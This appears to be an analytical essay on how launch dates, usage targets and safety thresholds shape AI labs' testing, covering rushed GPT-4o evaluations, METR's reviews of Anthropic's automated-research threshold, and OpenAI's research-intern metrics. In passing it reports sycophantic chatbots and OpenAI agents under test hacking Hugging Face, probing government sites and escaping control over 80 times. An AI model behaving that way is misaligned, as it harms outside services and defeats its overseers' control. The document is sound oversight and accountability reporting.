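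The growth in downloads does not show that xAI permitted the images to increase user active seconds. Musk had other reasons to favour permissive rules, including wanting to set Grok apart from its rivals, and the controversy brought publicity. The measure more plausibly influenced the companions, since a character that keeps people talking directly raises user active seconds. According to Herald Business, two former employees told The Information in 2026 that more than half of Grok's traffic involved adult content, which had caused objections inside the company.

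No comparably detailed account of usage targets for Google's or Meta's chatbots appears to be public. Google's parent company announced that its Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million that autumn, but a published count is not necessarily an internal target. Sycophancy in a model also doesn't prove that its maker was trying to increase usage. In figures that Willison quotes, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour by Claude in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, but there is no public evidence that a usage target caused it.

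## Launch dates and safety testing: testimony, denials and delays

A launch date is a target for everyone whose work must finish before the launch, including safety testers, who can't begin their final checks until engineers hand over the finished model. If a company plans to launch on 30 May and the engineers deliver on 23 May instead of 1 May, the testers have one week instead of about four, unless somebody moves the launch. Testing is an easy place to save time because it is easier to check whether the company met its date than whether the testing was thorough.

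### GPT-4o's week of testing

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that some of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressed to hurry their tests of GPT-4o that spring. The company's leaders had set a May launch for the model, the first major one it would test under its new Preparedness Framework. According to the article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing had begun, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." All three spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

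OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, answered that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team had decided not to repeat it.

Both sides agree about the week but disagree about whether the tests suffered. The representative gave some evidence that they had not. In the weeks before the launch, the team held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Company leaders had also agreed in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

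The fallback plan makes the party look less damning, because OpenAI could have kept its launch date and still acted on a bad result. Testers may also find it easier to report a problem when doing so won't cancel a launch. But someone had to recognise the problem in time, and the team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

Two former employees criticised the company under their own names. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its work on the long-term dangers of AI, resigned days after the launch of GPT-4o and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February, which is some evidence that the rushing began before GPT-4o.

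### From months to days

Held said that OpenAI would allow more time for testing in future. In April 2025, however, the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate the company's models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, got up to six months. One person said they had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. OpenAI replied that it could finish sooner because it had automated some of its tests.

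A hypothetical example shows how much the automation would have to achieve. Suppose testers are equally likely to notice a certain danger on any day, and have a 50% chance of noticing it within 60 days. In seven days their chance is 1 − 0.5^(7/60), or about 8%. If automation makes each day of testing ten times as productive, the chance rises to 1 − 0.5^(70/60), or about 55%. On these assumptions OpenAI's answer could be right, but automated tests mostly look for dangers people have already thought of. The GPT-4 testers may have needed two months because they did not yet know what to look for.

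### Looking for the harm

Shorter testing does harm if testers miss a danger or drop a test that would have found one. Releasing the safety report after launch also does harm, because nobody outside the company can question the results before people start using the model.

Late reports are the easiest to document. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it said that the model scored no higher than "medium" in any of the framework's risk categories. It published the score for each category on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) listed "medium" as the highest score at which the company could then release a model, and rated GPT-4o low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion. These scores matched what OpenAI had said at launch. Outsiders couldn't check that statement until the report came out, but the delay doesn't show that the tests themselves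 were late or poor.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. Two days later OpenAI released o3 with a safety report the same day, although the *Financial Times* had reported that some testers might have less than a week to test it. Prompt publication is therefore poor evidence that testers had enough time.

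The evidence that OpenAI dropped tests is weaker. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for the risk that a model could help someone make biological weapons. The o3 report included biological tests, so if the researchers were right, OpenAI had made the tests less thorough rather than abandoned them. An outsider would need to compare the test plans for successive models to know whether the tests had become less thorough.

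No public case clearly shows that a shortened schedule caused testers to miss a danger. The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 comes closest, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so another week of the same tests might not have helped. The lack of a clear case is only mildly reassuring, because a company may not know that it missed a danger, and if it found out later, it would have little reason to publicly blame its own schedule.

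### When schedules gave way

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. It estimated that the new monitoring would increase the computing power needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20%. Altman told TIME that safety mattered more than "any company's momentum", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

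The pause affected training more than imminent launches. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones, according to the Chinese business report *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra within about three weeks of announcing the pause. The pause therefore shows that a lab will interrupt training after a serious incident, not that it will postpone a finished product because testers want more time. Later, after its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

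Anthropic's delay had no such trigger, by its own account. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up the model. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

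Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, expect the delay to have much less effect on how soon AI becomes dangerous. In their model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they think this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because other research continues while pretraining waits, and Anthropic can use the results when pretraining starts. Lifland (2026) found in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that another of Amodei's measures could matter more. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If this continued throughout the period of rapid progress the group expects, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

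Six extra weeks of security work might prevent a theft of the AI model, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day with or without the delay. The forecast depends on a model of how AI research speeds itself up, which nobody can yet test against events. Still, it shows that a delay can set back a company's project by more time than it gives everyone else to prepare.

The same essay contains a clearer example of a company delaying releases for safety. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The launch therefore depends on a condition, and the safety work doesn't have to fit a date. Anthropic's staff will still judge whether the filters are good enough, and the pressure to release could influence that judgement.

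Outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause is a sacrifice for a lab or a convenience. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the next stage of their training. Another replied that if the pause were a cover, someone inside would probably expose it. Chinese readers raised a similar doubt about OpenAI, suggesting that a lab could use safety to explain away a training run that had gone badly.

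Both companies had commercial reasons to keep going. OpenAI announced its pause while some investors were complaining that its revenue was growing too slowly. Anthropic announced its own delay eleven days after raising $81 billion in its stock-market debut (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It had new shareholders to satisfy, but it could also afford to wait. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, had welcomed earlier slowdowns by both companies, but he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions.

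### Staff fears and a state's allegations

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of several frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Signed statements are more accountable than anonymous ones, but this one concerns the race in general, and the signatories did not allege that any particular company had cut a test short.

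In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November Axios report by Mills (2026), more than two dozen unnamed sources described debates inside the two companies, where many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

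OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to its pretraining delay. The number of sources suggests that the fears are shared by more than a few malcontents, but they concern what executives may do, and the models in question were still unreleased. Axios's account is therefore evidence that staff distrust their leaders' judgement and that both companies were holding back models they could have tried to sell.

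California has made the broadest accusation, in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, and ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack. It also asserts that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

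The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove first-hand. The attorney general complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, so the state may have seen little of how OpenAI's leaders set schedules or weighed objections. Even if a court accepts the figure of 80 incidents, it will need other evidence to decide whether haste caused them, because engineers can also build a weak test environment when they have plenty of time.

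### How far the testimony goes

The anonymous accounts from 2024, 2025 and 2026 agree with one another, and OpenAI's own representative confirmed the central fact of the first. Anonymity makes them harder to check, but the sources had good reasons for it. In June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees publicly asked AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public about risks. The companies' denials call for similar caution, because admitting to a rushed test could bring lawsuits and drive away customers.

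Nobody has counted how often a launch waited for testing. Reporters hear about the launches that upset people. A team that moves a date by ten days to repeat a test has no reason to call a newspaper, and its company may never have announced the original date. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice. Neither gives a count, but a lab could supply one by publishing, for each model, the launch date it first planned, the date testers received the final version and the date the model went on sale.

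## Outside reviews of safety thresholds

AI labs usually decide for themselves whether test results put a model over a safety threshold, even though they also face the consequences of crossing it. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, review two of its decisions about the threshold for automated AI research. In both reviews, METR saw unpublished evidence and disagreed with part of Anthropic's reasoning.

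### How Anthropic's threshold changed

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a model crossed the threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) stressed that this meant doing the whole job over many weeks, including working with colleagues, rather than just most of a junior researcher's short tasks. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to meet a security standard that Opus 4.5 already met and argue in writing that the model was well enough aligned, or closely enough monitored, to keep the risk from misaligned goals acceptable.

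By July 2026 Anthropic's policy had replaced this with two alternative tests: whether models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", and whether "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". For the second test, Anthropic must compare the current rate with the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

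The new wording is stricter in one way and possibly looser in another. Replacing every researcher is much harder than replacing one beginner, but progress could double while Anthropic still employed all its researchers.

Crossing the threshold now brings a longer list of duties. Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, and assess its models' alignment systematically. It also plans to make its own staff better at breaking its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to find flaws, and to submit its Risk Reports (regular public assessments of its models' dangers) to outside review. The plans do not include a pause. Anthropic's non-binding recommendation for the whole industry is that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to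 cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the updated research threshold among the policy changes since the previous report. The company revised the policy four times between April and July. The last revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the models in the report. Anthropic says it generally keeps some discretion because AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the new research threshold harder to understand but acceptable.

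Anthropic made an earlier change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter security. That security no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic called the change minor. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that outsiders couldn't judge this without knowing how many employees had such access.

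A company naturally rereads its rules when it is about to apply them, so a change just before a release can be innocent. It would be more suspicious if these changes always loosened the rules. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many loosened the rules and how many tightened them.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic had planned to use automated tests to rule out that a model could do a researcher's whole job, since a model that failed at short research tasks could hardly do so. But Opus 4.5 roughly reached the limits Anthropic had set in advance for ruling this out by tests alone, so the company also surveyed 18 of the model's heaviest users among its staff. None thought it could replace an entry-level researcher.

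By February 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, models scored too well on most of the automated tests for the tests to rule anything out. Anthropic therefore based its ruling mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR studied the survey's questions for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded 16 answers of "unlikely", and Anthropic would have ruled out the threshold despite those estimates.

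Eleven of the 16 employees gave the lowest answer at first. Anthropic sent the other five direct messages. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

One of the five never directly gave the answer that Anthropic counted. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR called the count a significant issue in its original review, but removed the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and that one did not answer directly.

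Anthropic sent messages only to the five employees whose answers implied more risk. If any of the other eleven had also misunderstood the question, but in a way that made them too dismissive of the model, nobody would have found out. METR saw only summaries of the messages, but had no reason to think they put strong pressure on the five. It rated this problem as minor.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its title included the safety level at stake, and staff were told in the opening line that the results would help decide whether to rule that level out. The table containing the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR accepted that telling staff the survey's purpose was not inappropriate in itself.

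METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them by 19%. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have overrated Opus 4.6, so this weakness doesn't suggest that the survey understated the danger.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. The company reasoned that a model unable to fully automate research posed little risk of this kind. METR replied that AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, and that this could speed up progress enormously. The doubling test in the July 2026 policy covers such a case. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development, although it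 thought the assumption was probably correct.

METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It based its judgment of the risk on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Neither kind of evidence is available when a lab first decides whether to release a model. Anthropic's decision was probably right, but its published case could not have shown this in February.

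The review was not fully independent because Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details.

### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic next assessed how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the August report that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to its products and systems. The company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...".

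*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

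The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. When METR later estimated the acceleration from benchmark scores, its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If the 1.97 estimate had a proportionally similar margin, and errors in either direction were equally likely, there would be about a 46% chance that the true value was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would lower this chance, but not enough to make it informative to state without qualification that the factor was below 2.

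The public statement also covered only part of the threshold, which Anthropic crosses if it either observes doubled progress or expects it. If a company thinks it is at 1.97 times and sees progress speeding up, it needs a reason for not expecting to reach 2 times soon.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arises.

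METR published a broader investigation the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

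| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026, on clearly specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic models' benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, with other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark scores with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

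METR offered two explanations for the low figure of 1.4. The benchmark scores may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The ratio depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose a lab's models gain 24 points on some index this year. That is double the rate if they averaged 12 points a year before AI helped much, but only 60% higher if the baseline is their best three generations, when they gained 15 points a year. Anthropic's threshold requires the comparison with the best period. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Brinsa notes that a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger than it was.

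METR also had to separate AI's contribution from other causes. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the rate of progress had exactly doubled, this guess would imply a rate of about 1.2 times the old one without AI's help. Anthropic's wording requires only that automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so a large error in the guess would not change the result.

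In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

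Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a description of how AI speeds up research could help a rival do the same. The redactions also disadvantage the company, because they hide evidence in its favour as well as evidence against it. The public must therefore rely on the judgement of a few evaluators, who did not all agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorsed a proposal for Congress to subpoena the information.

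Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further than METR's review and interpreted the published findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That week, the company had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted version.

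On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The company could therefore accept that it had crossed the threshold without withdrawing its August statement, which was about the speed-up so far.

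METR's findings may have influenced this decision, but Anthropic had other reasons to make it. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of a securities filing, so lawyers tend to favour disclosure. Some investors may also have welcomed the news that Anthropic's research was speeding up. Both incentives are weaker for a safety report, which may help explain why the company was more willing to declare the threshold met in November than in August.

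### A limit that moved the work elsewhere

Limits can also change what a lab does after a warning. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026, the total computing power used for reinforcement learning fell by roughly 2%, as calculated from OpenAI's figures. Suppose Astra-class models had been using 100 units. They lost 59.2 units, and other models gained 85% of that, or about 50 units. This was a 17.2% increase for the other models, so they must have been using about 293 units before. The total therefore fell from about 393 units to 384.

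The limit had a large effect on the models it covered but almost none on the total amount of reinforcement learning that week. Economists saw a similar pattern in the 1970s, when business shifted from restricted kinds of assets to unrestricted ones. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models altogether, so the first week doesn't show the full effect of the warning.

Moving the work was not necessarily an evasion. If the other models were far below the limit, OpenAI was sensibly using machines that would otherwise have stood idle. The shift would be more worrying if some of those models were nearly as capable as Astra but did not face the same restrictions. To slow dangerous research as a whole, a safety framework would have to limit total computing power or cover every model near the threshold.

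### Bias or honest difficulty

If limits bias measurement, labs are likely to get results just under them, as economists and hospitals did with their own thresholds, and to check results over a limit more closely than results under it. The figure of 1.97 fits the first prediction, and Anthropic's follow-up messages fit the second. But two decisions can't establish a pattern, and both may have innocent explanations.

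One problem is that the abilities the thresholds cover are hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite would take a person 16 hours or more. If a model attempted each of the five once, with a 50% chance of completing each, there would be a 37.5% chance that it completed at most one or at least four. Testers could therefore easily mistake it for a much weaker or much stronger model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

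In METR's May reviews, five criticisms of the survey had a clear direction. The lowest answer option covered everything up to 50%, the framing encouraged low answers, and Anthropic followed up only the high answers, counted a missing answer as a "no", and left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools. Each of these made the model seem further from the threshold or made the survey seem more conclusive. Errors caused by the difficulty of measurement should go in both directions. If each of the five had been equally likely to lean either way, the chance of all five leaning towards low risk would be 1 in 32.

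That figure overstates the case for bias. The criticisms are not independent, since the same few people may have written and summarised the survey. Reviewers checking a claim that risk is low also look mainly for mistakes that understate the risk.

Unclear definitions explain part of what happened. "Entry-level researcher" might mean someone who completes assigned experiments or someone who notices that an experiment is pointless, and a model could be much closer to replacing the first. Anthropic reported from its five follow-ups that some employees had a different threshold in mind, which is believable. But ambiguity can mislead people in either direction, so Anthropic had reason to question all 16 employees.

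Honest uncertainty has stronger support in the dispute over the factor of two. Greenblatt, who had no product to protect, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Anthropic's published estimates also rose as evidence accumulated, from at least 1.5 in late September to about 1.7 in a later system card. Since people without Anthropic's incentives also guessed too low, the company's low estimates don't require a special explanation.

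Some of Anthropic's methods worked against its apparent interest. For Opus 4.5, it tested several versions from different stages of training for dangerous abilities and used the highest score any of them achieved. A separate internal team criticised the results before they reached the chief executive. Anthropic itself disclosed that five employees had first given different answers about Opus 4.6, and it gave METR the evidence behind both statements that METR criticised.

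Anthropic's records showed 15 answers of "unlikely" and one unclear reply, which it summarized as "none of the participants". It privately estimated a factor of just under two, possibly more, and summarized this as "not yet by a factor of 2". Difficulty in measuring can't explain why the public account was more confident than the candid private one. The evidence for bias is therefore stronger for how Anthropic described its results than for how it obtained them. Carelessness remains a possible explanation, and METR did not accuse the company of deliberate deception.

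The motive was also weaker because crossing the threshold would have added little work. Anthropic wrote its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 regardless of the ruling, and the required security was already in place for Opus 4.5. But publicly announcing that AI could replace researchers might still have alarmed regulators or customers, and employees may have seen the threshold as a line they were not supposed to cross.

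### Better surveys and smaller steps

METR recommended some easy fixes for the survey. One was to add an answer such as "very unlikely", meaning less than 1%, or let people enter any percentage. It also recommended more participants, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model and with what access. A larger sample would help because a sample of 16 can miss a minority view. If 17% of all eligible staff thought the model had crossed the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

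Employees can misjudge how much a model helps them, and better surveys can't fix that. METR therefore also recommended tracking signs of faster progress directly, such as how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms use computing power and how much Anthropic spends on different parts of its research. These figures would give earlier warning than a question about full automation. They could become targets too, but a company would find it harder to adjust several years of spending records than one survey.

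Some critics think the thresholds have already lost much of their force. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its earlier commitment to pause unilaterally. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. According to the policy, if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

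Mowshowitz expects labs to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. That would be tolerable as long as the labs' judgement stayed good. But he thinks companies should honour thresholds even when they believe a case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. He also accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since a company that could never do so would avoid making strict ones.

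The reviews are another argument for keeping thresholds. METR could identify a miscounted answer and a misleading phrase because Anthropic had committed in writing to a definition and a factor of two. If the company had promised only to watch for rapid progress, "significantly faster" would have been a complete answer, and nobody could have asked whether 1.97 was close enough to two.

Anthropic's policy mentions the option of adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder duties, which would reduce the temptation to stay just under a line. In the earlier example of a limit at 50 points, a lab valued avoiding the duties at 6 and counted the risk and guilt of taking a point off a result as a loss of 2, so it gained 4 by reporting a true result of 50 as 49. If the same duties arrived in three equal steps, at 40, 50 and 60 points, avoiding each step would be worth only 2, and the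 lab would gain nothing by reporting 50 as 49.

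## Research milestones and counts of AI use: what companies measure about themselves

METR could question Anthropic's claims about automated research because Anthropic had let it see unpublished evidence. No outside reviewer appears to have examined OpenAI's research-intern milestone in the same way. OpenAI set and defined the goal, took the measurements, and announced that it had succeeded, but it also published many of the measurements, along with some frank warnings about them.

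### How the wording changed

Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced the goal on 28 October 2025 in a livestream, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). Altman said OpenAI might be completely wrong about the dates and had missed earlier goals "miserably". He also said the company aimed to run the system on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips labs use for AI, according to *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Pachocki described the goal again in March 2026, in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, and in April on a podcast, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026).

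| Date | Speaker | The intern as described |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pachocki | Interns that can "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power |
| October 2025 | Altman | "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" |
| March 2026 | Pachocki | A system that accepts tasks "that would take a person a few days" |
| April 2026 | Pachocki | A system that works mostly by itself, but for less time or on more specific tasks than a full AI researcher |
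| September 2026 | OpenAI, declaring success | A system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

Pachocki's first version was about OpenAI's researchers working faster. The version that OpenAI declared met is about what an agent can do, which is easier to demonstrate. An agent might complete a three-day task, but if a researcher spends two days explaining the task and correcting the result, the agent has saved only one day. The April and September versions also differ, since an agent that needs correcting every hour works under human direction but hardly "mostly autonomously".

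OpenAI did not invent the easier wording after seeing its results, because Pachocki was already talking about tasks of a few days in March, six months before the deadline. In April he expected to be able to give the system a particular idea for improving a model, but not an instruction to "go solve alignment". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* treats Altman's 2025 words and the September definition as the same goal, which is reasonable because the original wording was so loose that many systems could have met it.

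### Activity and results

Most of the figures OpenAI published with the announcement measure how much its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. Only a few measure whether the agents succeed.

| Finding | Activity or result? | What could produce it without better research |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday | Activity | Slower agents, or more of them on the same job |
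| Over $600 of model use a day by the median researcher | Activity | Longer sessions or a more expensive model |
| More experiments per active experimenter | Activity | More computing power |
| Fewer requests for technical help from colleagues | Partly a result | Staff giving up or asking elsewhere |
| Rising success rates on researchers' tasks | Result | Easier tasks or a lenient judge |
| Human intervention in over half of successful 4-to-8-hour tasks | Result, and a limit on the claim | Researchers stepping in when they don't need to |

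The 3.1 figure is the number of hours that agents ran divided by the number of hours that people worked. Suppose a researcher works for eight hours and keeps four agents running for 6.2 of those hours. The agents have run for 4 × 6.2 = 24.8 hours, or 3.1 eight-hour workdays, whether all four solved their problems or three made no progress. If the agents became twice as fast and did the same work, the figure would fall to 1.55. eWeek warned readers against interpreting the figure as three extra researchers. Kahn (2026) nevertheless begins *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* by calling it more than three days of "research output" for each human day.

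The spending figures use the prices that OpenAI charges outside customers, which may differ from its own costs. At $600 a day, the median researcher would use $150,000 worth of tokens in 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, and that by November the heaviest users had reached as much as $23,000. The Information quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, as predicting that researchers' use of Codex, the company's coding agent, will soon cost as much as hiring them. Because the company pays for the tokens, this spending is weaker evidence of usefulness than it would be if researchers paid for them themselves.

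The fall in requests for help is more persuasive because nobody seems to have made it a target. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw fewer visitors in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts to a main support channel also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that the questions had moved to. Troubleshooting is a small part of research, but agents appear to have replaced some of the human work in it.

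Success rates come closest to measuring what the goal was about. OpenAI had an AI system classify researchers' tasks by outcome and estimate how long each would have taken a person. OpenAI then left tasks with unclear outcomes out of the success rate. If 45 of 100 tasks succeed, 25 fail and 30 are unclear, this method gives 45/70, or 64%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

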